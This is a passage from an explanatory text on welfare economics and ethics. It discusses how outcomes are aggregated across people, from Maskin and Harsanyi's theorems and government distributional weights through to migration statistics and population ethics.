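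The same steps work for any two profiles with different sums. But once we subtract a different constant from each person's numbers, we can no longer say that the third person in A, at level 1, is worse off than the first, at level 20. An egalitarian who thinks we can often tell who is worse off will reject this starting point.

Eric Maskin's theorem of 1978 avoids this objection. He allowed comparisons of both levels and differences, and added separability and continuity to the other axioms, which, as we saw, leads to a sum of f(u) over everyone. Maskin also required the ranking to stay the same if we change the unit or the zero for everybody at once. The product fails this test, because if we add 10 to every level in our example, the products become 4,290 for A, 3,375 for B, 4,256 for C and 3,564 for D, so A replaces C as the best. The ranking stays the same under every such change only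 if f is a straight line, which gives us the plain sum.

Someone who wants to give extra weight to the badly off therefore has three ways to resist Maskin's conclusion. They can argue that well-being has a true zero, which permits the γ family, although the difficulty of finding one counts against this. They can also drop separability and use a rank-weighted sum, or drop continuity and use leximin. Neither the rank-weighted sum nor leximin needs a true zero. For example, adding 10 to every level adds 90 to all four rank-weighted scores and leaves their order unchanged. Unlike Harsanyi's arguments for the sum, neither theorem relies on how people choose under risk.

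### How governments weight money

Officials usually have estimates of what a policy is worth to people in money. Some governments multiply each group's gains and losses by a distributional weight, which is larger for poorer groups, before adding them up. The formula in HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising proposals, is

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3,

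where incomes are adjusted for the size and make-up of households. A pound counts as £2.46 for a group on half the national median income and £0.41 for a group on twice the median. Suppose a policy costs the richer group £500 and gives the poorer group £100. The weighted cost is £203 and the weighted benefit £246, so the policy looks worthwhile. With an exponent of 1, the cost would be £250 and the benefit £200. HM Treasury requires officials to show unweighted figures alongside weighted ones.

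The Treasury uses a different exponent to compare people living at different times. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting assumes 1.0 when it works out how much less an extra pound is worth to a richer future generation. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend 1.25 for both purposes and consider anything from 1 to 1.5 plausible. The review's technical annexes concede that inequality between people and inequality between dates are different, and describe the common value as a "simplifying public convention".

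Applying the weights also requires working out who benefits. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) examines the problem that benefits can pass from one market to others. If a better bus service pushes up rents, for example, some of the gain goes to landlords, who may have a much lower weight than the passengers.

In the United States, the Biden administration's 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the main guidance on analysing federal regulations, let agencies use distributional weights and suggested an exponent of 1.4. The Trump administration rescinded the revision in 2025, according to Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025). The report, whose author worked on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, still recommends the method but would keep the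 weights between 0.2, for people with incomes above about $140,000, and 5, for those with incomes below about $14,000. Without limits, effects on the very poor could swamp effects on everyone else. The report calls these limits "an arbitrary choice" and considers it more important that analysts agree on the same ones, so that their results are comparable.

### The value of money and the weight of a person

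The Treasury describes its 1.3 as an estimate of the elasticity of the marginal utility of income, which is the percentage by which the value of an extra pound falls when someone's income rises by 1%. On this description, the weights only convert pounds into well-being, and poorer people receive larger weights because money does more for them. A plain utilitarian can accept these weights, because the Treasury could still add up well-being without favouring anyone.

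A moral weight on the badly off applies to well-being itself, in addition to any allowance for the declining marginal value of money. Suppose one person has an income of £10,000 and another £40,000, and well-being rises with the logarithm of income. An extra pound then adds four times as much well-being to the poorer person's life. If we also rank outcomes by the γ family with γ = 1, we multiply this by the ratio of the richer person's well-being to the poorer person's, which depends on where we set the zero of well-being. If well-being is zero at an income of £1,000, the levels are 2.30 and 3.69, and the poorer person's pound counts about 6.4 times as much. If it is zero at £5,000, the levels are 0.69 and 2.08, and the pound counts 12 times as much.

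The distinction is clear in theory, but officials and economists often blur it. Freeman and Groom call the same 1.3 an "inequality aversion" parameter, although the Treasury presents it as an estimate about the value of income. Their annexes note that the Treasury's utilitarian framework leaves out curvature in the social welfare function, which would add to the curvature of utility. But some of the evidence they use could reflect either kind of curvature.

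| Evidence from the UK | Estimated exponent |
|---|---|
| How life satisfaction rises with income | 1.32 |
| Recent income tax schedule | 1.515 |
| How total consumption responds to interest rates | 1.584 |
| How much insurance people buy | 2.19 |

Life satisfaction data come closest to measuring how much money benefits people, but the estimate from them assumes that respondents space the points on the scale evenly and all use the scale the same way. Its confidence interval also includes 1. Choices about insurance and consumption show how people handle risk and time in their own lives, but a person's dislike of risk need not match anyone's view of inequality.

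To estimate the exponent from taxes, researchers assume that the government takes the same amount of utility from every taxpayer. The exponent is then ln(1 − marginal tax rate) ÷ ln(1 − average tax rate). For example, a marginal rate of 40% and an average rate of 30% give 1.43. But politicians also set taxes to raise revenue, encourage work and win votes. They may tax the rich more heavily both because they think an extra pound matters less to the rich and because they care more about the poor. If so, the estimate already includes some moral weight, and a planner who added a positive γ would count that weight twice.

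Combining the UK estimates gives an exponent of about 1.53, but the median recommendation in Freeman and Groom's own survey was 1. The annexes to the *Green Book Discount Rate Review* call their 1.25 a deliberate choice for public policy, not a figure from any one method. They also give the example of a transfer from someone who consumes twice as much as the recipient. With an exponent of 1, the transfer is worth making if less than half of the money is lost on the way. With 1.25 the limit is 58%, and with 2 it is 75%. Examples like this can help people decide how much they care about inequality, but they can't show how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to someone as they get richer.

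### What "arbitrary" could mean

When critics call the choice of function arbitrary, they may mean only that nobody knows which one is right. A realist about ethics can agree and still believe that one function is correct. On this view, somebody who picks γ = 1 without good evidence is guessing, but the guess may be right. The axioms give realism some support, since they let us argue that certain functions are mistaken. It is hard to defend ranking (8, 8, 1) above (9, 6, 4), for example. But ruling out bad answers doesn't show that there is exactly one good one. A realist has to believe that the correct γ might be 1.3 and not 1.31, and it is hard to imagine what could make that true.

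Freeman and Groom explain how to estimate a "true" discount rate that nobody can observe, even in hindsight. They define it as the rate we would calculate if we knew exactly which welfare function the government wants to maximise. Their use of "true" therefore doesn't imply realism, because a government with different aims would have a different true rate.

Bergson and Samuelson treated a social welfare function as an expression of somebody's ethical opinions. If Ann prefers B because she cares most about the worst-off, her choice is no more arbitrary than her other moral convictions. She can give reasons for it, and Bob can give reasons for preferring A. But a government's choice of whose function to use may be arbitrary. The review's annexes warn officials not to choose ethical parameters as "philosopher-kings" and hide their judgements inside a formula. They say governments should publish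 the reasons, the evidence and the remaining disagreements. Doing so makes the choice more accountable, but it doesn't mean everyone shares the evaluator's view.

On a third view, several functions are permissible and no fact or reason determines which one to use. A government could reasonably use any γ between 0 and 2, say, but not the median. Choosing within this range can leave some people worse off, unlike choosing which side of the road to drive on, where everyone benefits as long as drivers agree. A choice between A and C changes one person's well-being by 11 points and each of the others' by 3, and the people who lose could fairly ask why the government didn't use another permissible function.

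A planner who accepts the third view also can't switch freely between permissible functions. Suppose society is at C, (9, 6, 4). The planner uses the sum and moves to A, (20, 3, 1), because 24 is more than 19. Later option E, (8, 5, 3), becomes available. This time the planner uses the product and moves from A to E, because 120 is more than 60. Each decision follows a permissible function, but everyone is now worse off than they were at C. Using either function for both decisions would have avoided this. So even if nothing makes one permissible function better than another, the planner has a reason to pick one and keep to it.

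## Arguments that the sum is the only defensible function

In papers from 1953 and 1955, John Harsanyi argued that anyone who handles risk rationally and cares only about how things go for individual people must rank outcomes by a sum of utilities.

### From gambles to a weighted sum

The 1955 theorem is about prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. It has three premises, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state in terms of how good a prospect is:

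1. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person obeys expected utility theory. This means we can give every outcome a utility number so that better prospects have a higher probability-weighted average of these numbers.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall obeys expected utility theory too.
3. The Pareto principle holds for prospects as well as for outcomes. Philosophers call this ex-ante Pareto, because it applies before anyone knows how a gamble will turn out.

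If all three are true, we can give each person a positive weight so that a prospect is better overall exactly when the weighted sum of people's expected utilities is higher.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove a simple case with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so on each person's scale a banana gets 1 and a coconut gets 0. Suppose Ann finds an apple exactly as good as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. Her utility for an apple is then 0.6. Suppose Bob's utility for a strawberry is 0.5. On the overall scale, giving both people bananas scores 1 and giving both coconuts scores 0. We want to find the overall score for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

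1. Imagine two ways of using a coin. In the "together" prospect, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the "separate" prospect, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has a 50% chance of an apple either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. So the two prospects are equally good for each of them, and by ex-ante Pareto they are equally good overall.
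2. By the second premise, the score of each prospect is the average of the scores of its two outcomes. Coconuts for both score 0, so the score for (apple, strawberry) must equal the score for (apple, coconut) plus the score for (coconut, strawberry).
3. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann has anything at stake. So (apple, coconut) is as good as a 60% chance of (banana, coconut) and a 40% chance of coconuts for both. If (banana, coconut) scores w, then (apple, coconut) scores 0.6w. In the same way, if (coconut, banana) scores v, then (coconut, strawberry) scores 0.5v.
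4. The score we wanted is therefore 0.6w + 0.5v, a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's.

The addition comes from the way expected utility theory treats probabilities. When two benefits occur in different possible outcomes, the theory adds their contributions. Ex-ante Pareto then requires us to also add the contributions of benefits that occur in the same outcome.

An egalitarian will object to the first step. Suppose the coin decides between 10 units of well-being and none. Ann and Bob end up at (10, 10) or (0, 0) in the together prospect, and at (10, 0) or (0, 10) in the separate prospect. Each person has the same chances in both prospects, but the separate prospect is certain to leave one of them much worse off than the other. Anyone who thinks this inequality is bad in itself, even if the separate prospect is no worse for Ann or Bob, will reject ex-ante Pareto.

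Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have another argument against this premise. They think we should decide as we would if we had full information. Suppose a planner can either give two people a well-being of 4.9 each or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0, and that a gamble is as good for someone as the average well-being it offers them. The toss gives each person an average of 5, so it is better for both, and ex-ante Pareto favours it. But a planner who knew how the coin would land would know who would get 0, and might well choose 4.9 each whichever person that was. It seems odd to choose the toss just because we don't know who will lose. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that both people have reason to want the toss, and that a planner who refuses it makes both of their prospects worse.

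The other premises can also be disputed. Expected utility theory requires each person to be able to rank all prospects, and many people can't. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, represent an undecided person by a set of utility functions. They derive weighted sums for the planner from a new version of the Pareto principle, but the planner then has a set of sums that may rank the same prospects differently.

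If we accept the three premises, we can't rank outcomes by the minimum, the median or a rank-weighted sum. But the weights w and v could still be almost anything. If bananas for both score 1, the argument in the second step implies that w + v = 1. A planner could give Ann and Bob 0.5 each, or give Ann 0.99 and Bob 0.01, and satisfy all three premises either way.

### Where equal weights could come from

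Harsanyi believed that a planner who chooses weights is in effect comparing Ann's well-being with Bob's, much as rational people act as if they assigned probabilities to events even when they have little evidence about how likely they are. But acting as if one unit for Ann were worth one unit for Bob doesn't make the two equal, and a planner with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 is also acting as if some comparison were true.

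Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding anonymity, which makes Ann at 9 and Bob at 4 exactly as good as Ann at 4 and Bob at 9. The weighted sum satisfies this only if moving from 4 to 9 adds as much for Ann as for Bob. Applying the same reasoning to every pair of levels puts both people on one scale, apart from a constant that never affects the ranking. This works only if we already know when Ann and Bob are equally well off.

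*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) derives equal weights from preferences alone by adding three assumptions to Harsanyi's. The first is that the ranking stays the same if people exchange preferences. The second is that it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of unavailable options. The third, which is new, is that removing an option doesn't change how the others rank if each person finds that option exactly as good as some gamble on the others. The gamble may differ from person to person.

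Peitler and Schlag prove that the planner must set each person's worst available option to 0 and best to 1, then add up the results. The proof depends mainly on the assumption about comparable options. A comparable option is never better than all the others, or worse than all the others, for anyone. Adding or removing one therefore doesn't change anyone's best or worst level, and only those two levels can matter for setting a person's scale.

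The proof uses imaginary options, one for each person, that are best for that person and worst for everybody else. These options differ only in whose favourite they are, so the planner must be indifferent between them. If each person's scale runs from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, Ann's favourite scores Ann's weight and Bob's favourite scores Bob's, so the weights must be equal. We can then remove the imaginary options without changing how the real ones rank.

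This gives the zero-one rule an argument its rivals lack. When we equalised variances, adding a repainted copy of Ann's favourite outcome could change the result. Peitler and Schlag's assumption excludes such effects because the copy is a comparable option. However, the zero-one rule still gives the ice cream and the headache equal weight.

An example that Peitler and Schlag borrow from David Pearce shows how much this can matter. Under option x, four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we scale everyone's utility using only these two options, each of the four scores 1 for the extra toy, the fifth scores 1 for the cure, and x beats y by 4 to 1.

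Peitler and Schlag's other version of the rule gives a better answer. Each person's scale runs from the worst to the best of all possible options in the setting, including unavailable ones. If these include options in which each of the other children dies, an extra toy is worth very little on any child's scale, and y wins. They get this version by restoring the requirement that removing any option never affects the ranking of the others, and by allowing some preferences about unavailable options to count. But somebody must then decide what belongs in the setting.

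They apply this second version to a monopolist who can charge students and adults different prices. With separate prices, students pay $20 and adults pay $35. With a single price, everyone pays $30. Economists usually add up consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay.

| | Separate prices | Single price |
|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
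| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total surplus | $71,250 | $82,500 |
| Each student's utility, from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Each adult's utility, from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The single price gives the larger total surplus. But if there are as many students as adults, separate prices give the larger sum of utilities, because under a single price students lose a larger share of their possible benefit than adults gain of theirs. The single price gives the larger sum of utilities only if students make up less than about 29% of the group. Both methods add, so someone convinced that addition is right can still reach opposite conclusions about a policy by choosing different units.

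### Tossing a coin for an indivisible good

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory. Suppose Ann and Bob need the same medicine equally badly, and there is only one dose. We could give it to Ann, or toss a coin for it. With equal weights, Harsanyi's theorem implies that the two options are equally good, because exactly one person gets the medicine either way. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Bob a fair chance.

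Ex-ante Pareto doesn't settle whether the toss is better than giving the dose to Ann, since the toss is better for Bob and worse for Ann. But under expected utility theory, if giving the dose to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob, a gamble between the two can't be better than either.

A common reply is that we have left something out of the outcomes. Bob may be worse off if we pass him over without giving him a chance than if he loses a fair toss. Suppose getting the medicine is worth 1, losing the toss is worth 0, and being passed over without a chance is worth −0.1. Giving the dose to Ann then leads to (1, −0.1), which sums to 0.9, while the toss leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1), each of which sums to 1. The toss is therefore better, and preferring it is consistent with expected utility theory.

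One problem with this reply is that if we may add details to an outcome whenever the theory gives an unwelcome answer, the theory no longer rules out much. The reply also conflicts with the proof's assumption that anything that can happen to Ann can be combined with anything that can happen to Bob. Harsanyi made this assumption without stating it until 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it is harmless because we can apply ethical theories to any logically possible case. But there is no possible case in which Ann wins a fair toss against Bob while Bob is passed over without one. Other proofs of the theorem don't need the assumption, but they don't guarantee a unique set of weights.

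Defenders of expected utility can also object that a preference for tossing the coin would keep us from ever handing over the medicine. If the coin favours Ann, we again have to choose between giving her the dose and tossing for it, and if tossing was better before, it should be better now. Diamond's supporters will answer that Bob has already had his chance. That is sensible, but it makes the history of the case part of what we are evaluating, much as the first reply did.

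Diamond's case gives us no reason to prefer another function to the sum. The lowest level is 0 whether or not we toss the coin, and any other function that ignores who has which level also gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same score. If fair chances matter in themselves, we can't capture their value by applying a different formula to the final levels.

### Whether the utilities measure well-being

Harsanyi's theorem implies that we should add utilities, and a utility in his sense is a number that represents how good gambles are for someone. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that this number may not measure well-being, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991.

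Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. For the profile (4.41, 4.41), the utilities are 2.1 and 2.1, which sum to 4.2. For (9, 1), they are 3 and 1, which sum to 4. A planner who follows Harsanyi's theorem therefore prefers (4.41, 4.41), although its total well-being is only 8.82, compared with 10 for (9, 1). This planner gives extra weight to the badly off and so isn't a utilitarian.

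The same square root determines how one person should handle risk. A coin toss between well-being of 9 and 1 has an expected utility of 2, the same as a certain 4, so a certain 4.41 is better than the toss. If utility is instead proportional to well-being, the toss is as good as a certain 5, and so better than 4.41. Given Harsanyi's premises and anonymity, the right amount of caution about gambles with one person's well-being is also the right amount of concern about inequality between people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider this link important even if it doesn't prove utilitarianism. Because of it, nobody can consistently accept the premises, recommend caution about such gambles and rank outcomes by total well-being.

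Harsanyi would need what John Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis to complete the case for utilitarianism. This is the claim that one prospect is at least as good for someone as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as great. As Broome notes, this looks implausible. It implies that a 50% chance of doubling your well-being exactly makes up for a 50% chance of losing all of it, and that slightly better odds would make the gamble worth taking.

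Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument for the hypothesis. Anonymity gave everyone the same utility function, so the same attitude to risk must be correct for everyone, and neutrality looks less arbitrary than any particular degree of caution. But it may instead be good for a cautious person to have a safe life and for a bold person to take chances. If so, the premises can't all be true, and ex-ante Pareto is an obvious one to give up.

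Harsanyi never really answered Sen's objection. He accused Sen of a "camouflage operation", in which a planner adds up utilities as a utilitarian would but refuses to call them welfare. In an imaginary dialogue, Sen said that his own welfare numbers came from introspection and that he didn't expect to find them in anyone's behaviour.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning whether Sen's objection has a clear meaning. Sen and Weymark assume that well-being comes in definite amounts, which utility may or may not match. Greaves thinks that people who wrote about amounts of well-being before the 1940s hadn't settled what an amount was.

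She compares this with the size of boxes. If all the boxes are cubes, everyone can agree which of two is bigger by seeing which fits through a narrower door. But when someone says that one box is "twice as big" as another, they may mean twice the width, twice the area of a side or twice the volume, and ordinary talk about bigger boxes doesn't settle which. The word "mass" was similarly ambiguous in Newtonian physics. Relativity distinguishes an object's rest mass from a mass that increases with speed, and modern textbooks just choose a definition. The philosopher Hartry Field argued that no fact settled which of the two earlier physicists had meant.

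On this view, Harsanyi was also choosing a definition. He could define two differences in well-being as equal when they balance each other in a gamble, and this would make an unclear idea precise without replacing it with a different one. With that definition, his theorem supports a weighted form of utilitarianism. Greaves accepts that the theorem doesn't establish equal weights, and she tentatively concludes that the older terms were unclear in this way.

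The strength of her reply depends on whether well-being already has units that don't come from gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several candidates:

| How to measure a difference in well-being | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Count how many people would have to gain one benefit to match another | That we should add across people, which is what we wanted to prove |
| Count how many years in one condition would match a year in another | That well-being adds up over time, so extra years never matter less |
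| Count the just-noticeable steps in pleasure between two states | That each step is worth the same to everyone |
| Use a physical quantity such as the firing rate of certain neurons | That the same physical change always has the same value |
| Judge directly whether swapping one outcome for another is as good as a second swap | That such judgements are consistent enough to give numbers |

None of these is obviously what everyone meant by an amount of well-being, which supports Greaves. But hedonists have a good reason to prefer a scale based on felt pleasure. Kahneman and colleagues' method of comparing intensities by duration doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to gambles. For someone who accepts their scale, Sen's question has a definite meaning, and the answer could be that utility and well-being differ.

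If Greaves is right, a planner can rank outcomes without settling how to use the word "well-being". The planner needs to know which gambles are good for people and how to compare one person with another. The planner will then choose the same outcome whether the method is described as adding up well-being or as adding up a curved function of it. The description does affect what the total represents. If gambles define the unit, a total of 19 doesn't mean that 19 units of happiness existed before anyone thought about risk.

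### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's other argument, from 1953, starts with an observer who must choose between outcomes without knowing which person they will be, and who has an equal chance of being each one. Harsanyi thought the observer's preferences would be impartial, because nobody can favour themselves without knowing which person they are. The observer is also sympathetic. When they imagine being Ann, they adopt her tastes and rank prospects by how good they are for her.

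An observer who obeys expected utility theory will choose the outcome with the highest expected utility. With n people, each has a probability of 1/n, so this is

u₁/n + u₂/n + … + uₙ/n,

which is the average. The choice of outcome is the same as if the observer added up the utilities, as long as the number of people is fixed.

The observer must still put Ann and Bob on one scale. Suppose the observer scores being Bob with a banana at 1 and being Bob with a coconut at 0, but scores being Ann with those fruits at 0.8 and 0.2. Ann's 0.6 for an apple becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56, and averaging this with Bob's 0.5 for a strawberry gives 0.53. Ann's gains count only 60% as much as they would on a scale from 0 to 1. Another observer might give Ann different scores, which is the problem Greaves and Lederman found with extended sympathy. Sen's objection also applies, because the observer averages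 utilities, which may not be proportional to well-being.

An observer's choice among three of the policies from the previous section, A at (20, 3, 1), B at (5, 5, 5) and C at (9, 6, 4), depends on their attitude to risk. An observer who cares only about expected well-being chooses A, which has an average of 8. If the observer's utility is the square root of well-being, C is best, with an average utility of about 2.48 compared with 2.40 for A. A much more cautious observer could choose B without violating expected utility theory.

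John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) made this kind of thought experiment famous, also favoured something like B. His choosers represent social classes instead of individuals, and he didn't allow them to use probabilities. He argued that they should follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is best. He thought this extreme caution was reasonable because the choosers are settling the basic terms of their whole lives and can't try again if things go badly.

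Harsanyi replied that maximin is a terrible rule for ordinary decisions. Someone who followed it would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Harsanyi and reject Rawls's ban on probabilities. Rawls worried that ignorance doesn't justify treating possibilities as equally likely. But Harsanyi made the observer's chances of being Ann or anyone else equal so that the observer would give everyone equal consideration, not because he had estimated those chances. This answers the worry about evidence but leaves open how cautious the observer should be. Rawls also thought that utilitarians ignore the difference between one person's life and many people's lives, and a better theory of risk wouldn't answer that objection.

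Expected utility theory does not by itself require rational people to aim for the highest average well-being, because expected utility is an average over possibilities rather than over people. Harsanyi's argument therefore can't be shortened to the claim that rational people maximise an average. Suppose Cat scores each outcome by its lowest level of well-being and ranks gambles by their expected score. A coin toss between A and B has an expected score of (1 + 5)/2 = 3, so she prefers C, which scores 4. Cat obeys expected utility theory, but an average utilitarian would prefer the toss, because it offers an average of 6.5 and C offers only 6.33.

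A selfish person can also maximize expected utility, by giving high utility only to outcomes that are good for themselves. To reach the average, we must also assume that people should choose as if they might be anyone, with an equal chance of being each person, and that the utilities measure well-being on one scale. These are claims about morality and measurement, and a person can reject them without being irrational about risk.

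Choosing as if you would live every life in turn removes the risk. Nebel used this idea from C. I. Lewis only to define a sum, but we can also use it to decide between outcomes. If you had to live all three lives in A, you would get 20, 3 and 1 for certain, so your dislike of gambling would be irrelevant. If the lives simply add up, A gives you 24 and C gives you 19. The two thought experiments also differ about extra people. Adding someone at level 5 to C makes the sequence of lives better, since you live one more good life, but it lowers the observer's average from 6.33 to 6.

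Imagining that you live every life in turn is a vivid way to take other people's interests seriously, but it makes trade-offs look easier than they are. If you live the life at level 1 and later the life at level 20, the good life makes up for the bad one. A real person at level 1 never lives the other life. The observer's gamble has a related weakness, because that person never had a one in three chance of being at level 20.

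### Reaching the sum without comparing totals

Some critics of utilitarianism object to any argument that weighs one group's combined well-being against another's. The philosopher John Taurek, for example, refused to weigh the combined value of several people against the value of one. In *Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation*, Gustafsson replies that utilitarians can defend all their rankings of outcomes with the same population without making such a comparison.

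He starts from an argument that some of these critics accept. Suppose we can save one person, giving well-being levels of (4, 0, 0), or two others, giving (0, 4, 4). Saving only the first person is as good as saving only the second, (0, 4, 0), because the outcomes differ only in who is saved. Saving the third as well is better for that person and worse for nobody. So saving two is better than saving one, and we can conclude this without adding up anyone's well-being.

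This argument works only when everyone's stake is equal. It doesn't settle whether (4, 0, 0) is better than (0, 3, 3), where the two people in the larger group each gain less. A rule that always gives priority to the best-off person satisfies all the principles used so far but ranks (4, 0, 0) higher. Gustafsson therefore adds a principle about individual stakes. If each person would gain or lose as much in one choice as in another, and the options in the first choice are equally good, then so are the options in the second.

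With Ann, Bob and Cat in that order, the argument goes like this:

1. (2, 0, 2) is as good as (0, 2, 2), because only Ann and Bob have swapped levels.
2. Ann is 2 points better off in (4, 0, 0) than in (2, 2, 0), Bob is 2 points worse off, and nothing changes for Cat. These are exactly the stakes in the first step, so (4, 0, 0) is as good as (2, 2, 0).
3. (2, 2, 0) is as good as (0, 2, 2), because only Ann and Cat have swapped levels.
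4. (0, 3, 3) is better than (0, 2, 2), because Bob and Cat gain and Ann loses nothing.
5. So (0, 3, 3) is better than (4, 0, 0).

Gustafsson proves that the same method works for any finite group of at least two people. His principles are all true if and only if the better outcome is always the one with the greater total. Unlike Harsanyi, he doesn't need probabilities or the assumption that every pair of outcomes is comparable. He needs a common scale for levels and differences, but no true zero, so his argument still works if there is no such thing as the total amount of well-being in a population.

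The steps resemble the proof by d'Aspremont and Gevers in the previous section, except that Gustafsson allows us to know who is better off than whom. His principle about stakes makes this knowledge irrelevant. An egalitarian will therefore reject the second step, because Ann and Bob are at 4 and 0 in one outcome and at 2 and 2 in the other, and the egalitarian thinks the equal outcome is better. The swap in the first step doesn't change the amount of inequality, so it gives us no reason to ignore inequality in the second. Gustafsson acknowledges that egalitarians dispute the principle about stakes, and claims only that it doesn't depend on comparing groups.

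He supports that claim with a rule that Derek Parfit discussed, under which the best outcome is the one where the largest individual loss is smallest. This rule never combines different people's losses, but it satisfies the principle about stakes. It also gives critics of aggregation a reason to examine the last step. In a direct choice between (4, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 3), Ann could lose 4, while Bob and Cat could lose only 3 each, so the rule favours (4, 0, 0). Yet each of the first four steps also holds under the rule. A critic who follows it therefore avoids the sum by giving up a consistent ranking of outcomes. They must say that (4, 0, 0) is as good as (2, 2, 0), that (2, 2, 0) is as good as (0, 2, 2), and that (0, 3, 3) is better than (0, 2, 2), but that (4, 0, 0) is better than (0, 3, 3).

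## Which people and how many are counted

The arguments for the sum in the previous section compare outcomes that contain the same people. But people move, have children and die, and each of these events changes whose well-being an aggregate includes.

Suppose country P has three residents with well-being levels of 2, 2 and 4, and country R has two, both at 8. The person at 4 moves to R and rises to 6, and nobody else's well-being changes.

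| Average well-being of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| P's residents | 2.67 | 2 |
| R's residents | 8 | 7.33 |
| All five people | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| People born in P | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| People born in R | 8 | 8 |

Nobody is worse off, but the average falls in both countries, because the migrant was above P's average and is now below R's. If each government aimed to raise its residents' average, both would try to stop her from moving. National totals depend on borders too, so R's total rises from 16 to 22 although its original residents gain nothing.

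Development statistics also depend on who is counted. Clemens and Pritchett (2008), in *Income per natural*, give the example of a Salvadoran who takes a factory job. If the job is in San Salvador and raises her income by 30%, average income in El Salvador goes up. If it is in Texas and raises her income by 500%, her gain doesn't count toward El Salvador's average, apart from any money she sends home. Clemens and Pritchett prefer to average the incomes of everyone born in a country, wherever they live now, because "people, not patches of earth, have well-being."

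For Guyana in 2000, this figure was 104% higher than income per resident. It was 50% higher for a group of countries with 42.8 million residents between them, 20% higher for a group with 235 million, and 10% higher for a group with 1.1 billion. Of the Haitian-born people in Haiti or the United States who had more than $10 a day, 82% were in the United States.

These estimates are rough. Clemens and Pritchett used the American census to predict what migrants earn in other rich countries, which they call a "heroic assumption". Their predictions were too low for 94 of the 99 countries of birth they checked against Australian data. They attribute about three quarters of the gap between the two averages to migration itself. The estimates also measure income rather than well-being, and counting by birthplace is still a choice about whom to include, since any children the Salvadoran has in Texas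 count as Americans.

### How much numbers matter

Moving people between countries doesn't change who belongs to humanity, but births do. We can write many rules for comparing populations of different sizes as

nᵃ × average,

where n is the number of people and a determines how much numbers matter. If a is 0, the rule is the average, and if a is 1, it is the total. Stuart Armstrong mentions a "square-total" view, which multiplies the total by the population again, so a is 2.

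| a | Ten people at 10 | A hundred people at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 31.6 | 20 |
| 1 (total) | 100 | 200 |
| 2 (square-total) | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The ten people rank higher only if 10ᵃ is less than 5, so a must be below about 0.7. All these rules agree when the population is fixed, so arguments about fixed populations can't tell us what a should be. The choice has practical consequences, and *Population Ethics*, an online introduction, lists the risk of human extinction among the questions at stake. On the total view, extinction would prevent an enormous amount of good, whereas on the average view, losing future generations is bad only if their lives would be better than average.

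Some people argue that if we are unsure which view is right, we should mostly follow the total view, because its stakes grow with the population. Armstrong replies that by this reasoning the square-total view should outweigh both. He suggests comparing the views by the zero-one rule instead, which gives each view's best outcome a score of 1. Suppose the average view's best outcome is ten people at 100, and the total view's best is a quadrillion people at 1. Ten trillion people at 60 then score 0.6 on each view, or 1.2 altogether, while neither extreme scores more than 1.01. This rule lets us hedge between values of a, but it gives us no evidence about which value is correct.

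We can test a choice of a by asking how well off an extra person would have to be for adding them to make no difference. In a large population, one more person raises nᵃ by a fraction of about a/n. To cancel this, the average must fall by the same fraction, which happens if the newcomer's well-being is about (1 − a) times the existing average. That level is the average itself when a is 0, about half the average when a is 0.5, and zero when a is 1.

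The square-total view, where a is 2, can count adding a miserable life as an improvement. Ten people at 10 score 1,000. If we add an eleventh at −5, the total drops to 95, but the score rises to 11 × 95 = 1,045. The same can happen when a is less than 1, if existing lives are bad enough. With a at 0.5, ten people at −10 score −31.6, and adding someone at −4 raises the score to −31.4. Adding a life that is bad for the person living it can count as an improvement unless a is 1.

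That seems to favor the total, but no value of a avoids both problems, because the Repugnant Conclusion follows from every a above 0. Even when a is 0.1, more than a hundred billion people at level 1 would be better than ten people at level 10.

### Testing the average

The average is attractive because it measures how well people live rather than how many there are. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, and Harsanyi's impartial observer would maximise it. But that observer is certain to exist, so the argument can't show whether creating more people would be good.

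Removing anyone below the average raises it. If we remove the person at 4 from (9, 6, 4), the average rises from 6.33 to 7.5. If the numbers measure current well-being, killing her has this effect. Someone who favors averages can avoid this by averaging lifetime well-being over everyone who ever lives. The victim is then still counted, and if her early death reduces her lifetime level from 4 to 2, the average falls to 5.67.

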